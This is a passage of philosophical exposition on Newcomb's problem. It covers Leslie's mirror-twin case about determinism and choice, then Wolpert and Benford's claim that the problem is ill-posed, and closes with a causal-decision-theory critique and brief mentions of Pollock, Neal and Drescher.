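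Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it he feels flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetric, and the figure facing him is a perfect left-right reversed replica who moves exactly as he does. Leslie infers that the universe must be deterministic. This doesn't trouble him, because he has never thought determinism rules out freedom, and he is glad that quantum randomness doesn't interfere with his decisions. He even wonders whether he has twice the power he thought, since his double will do whatever he does. A causal decision theorist would deny that he has any power over his double, but she could agree that he is free to choose his own act.

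The objection that determinism leaves us with no choices also applies outside Newcomb's problem. If it were right, no one could choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, yet taking the $5 would still be a mistake. Someone who accepts that ordinary choices can be rational or irrational in a deterministic world needs a reason to treat the two boxes differently. The critics' best reason is that an agent can't choose, at the last moment, to have been the one-boxing type all along. But that is a disagreement about whether to evaluate a single act or a whole policy, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent is free.

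### Whether the problem is properly posed

Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, and that Newcomb's description fails to specify which one it is. (Benford worked with Newcomb, who said that he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.) They write y for your choice and g for the predictor's guess. The joint probability of the two can be broken up in two ways:

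P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

A character called Fearful thinks that the predictor controls P(g | y), its accuracy for each choice, and that he controls P(y), the probability of each choice. If the predictor is perfect, his best strategy is to take one box with certainty, which earns him $1,000,000.

Realist writes the joint probability of his choice y and the predictor's guess g as P(y | g)P(g). He thinks the predictor controls P(g) and he controls P(y | g). Since he doesn't know the guess, he gives each choice the same probability whatever the guess was. His best strategy is to take both boxes, which earns him $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever P(g) is.

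Wolpert and Benford prove that the two characters can't both have the control they claim. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and you are equally likely to take one box or two. Then you take one box in 90% of the cases where it predicted one-boxing and in 10% of the cases where it predicted two-boxing. Realist needs those two percentages to be equal. Conversely, if you take both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction was, the predictor can't be perfectly accurate. The conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford consider the usual emphasis on a near-perfect predictor a distraction. They conclude that each game has a correct answer, and that the paradox comes from treating the two games as one.

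Wolpert and Benford's proof has an exception. If you are certain to take one box, or certain to take both, your choice has the same probability whatever the predictor guessed, and the predictor can have any level of accuracy. Realist's assumption and Fearful's are then compatible. Wolpert and Benford note that being certain to take one box is the better of the two. Many of the agents in this debate settle on one act for definite reasons, and in their case the proof doesn't force a choice between the two games.

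Realist is also a poor representative of two-boxers. He assumes that his choice is statistically independent of the forecast, whereas a causal decision theorist can accept that choices and forecasts match 99% of the time. She assigns each forecast the same probability whichever act she is considering, because neither act *causes* the forecast. Wolpert and Benford deliberately leave causation out because they find the concept too controversial.

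The omission is clearest when they reverse the order of events. Their analysis doesn't refer to time, so it gives the same results if the predictor makes its "prediction" after you choose, perhaps by watching you. They think this makes the contrast starker, since Realist must now believe that he can hide his choice completely. But if the predictor fills the boxes after watching you, your choice causes their contents, and CDT recommends taking one box. A causal decision theorist sees these as two different problems because she thinks what matters most is whether your choice causes the contents, and their analysis leaves that out.

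The more general complaint, that the usual description is incomplete, has a better basis. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), John Pollock argues that the standard arguments on both sides are incomplete because they must consider how the predictor makes its prediction. He thinks that doing so supports a form of CDT. Neal also starts from the predictor's method, but he takes one box if the method is a detailed simulation and two if it sorts people into categories. The two formal versions of Drescher's problem have the same payoffs, an accurate predictor and an agent that follows the same rule. The agent wins the million in one version and $1,000 in the other because of what it and the predictor can each prove.
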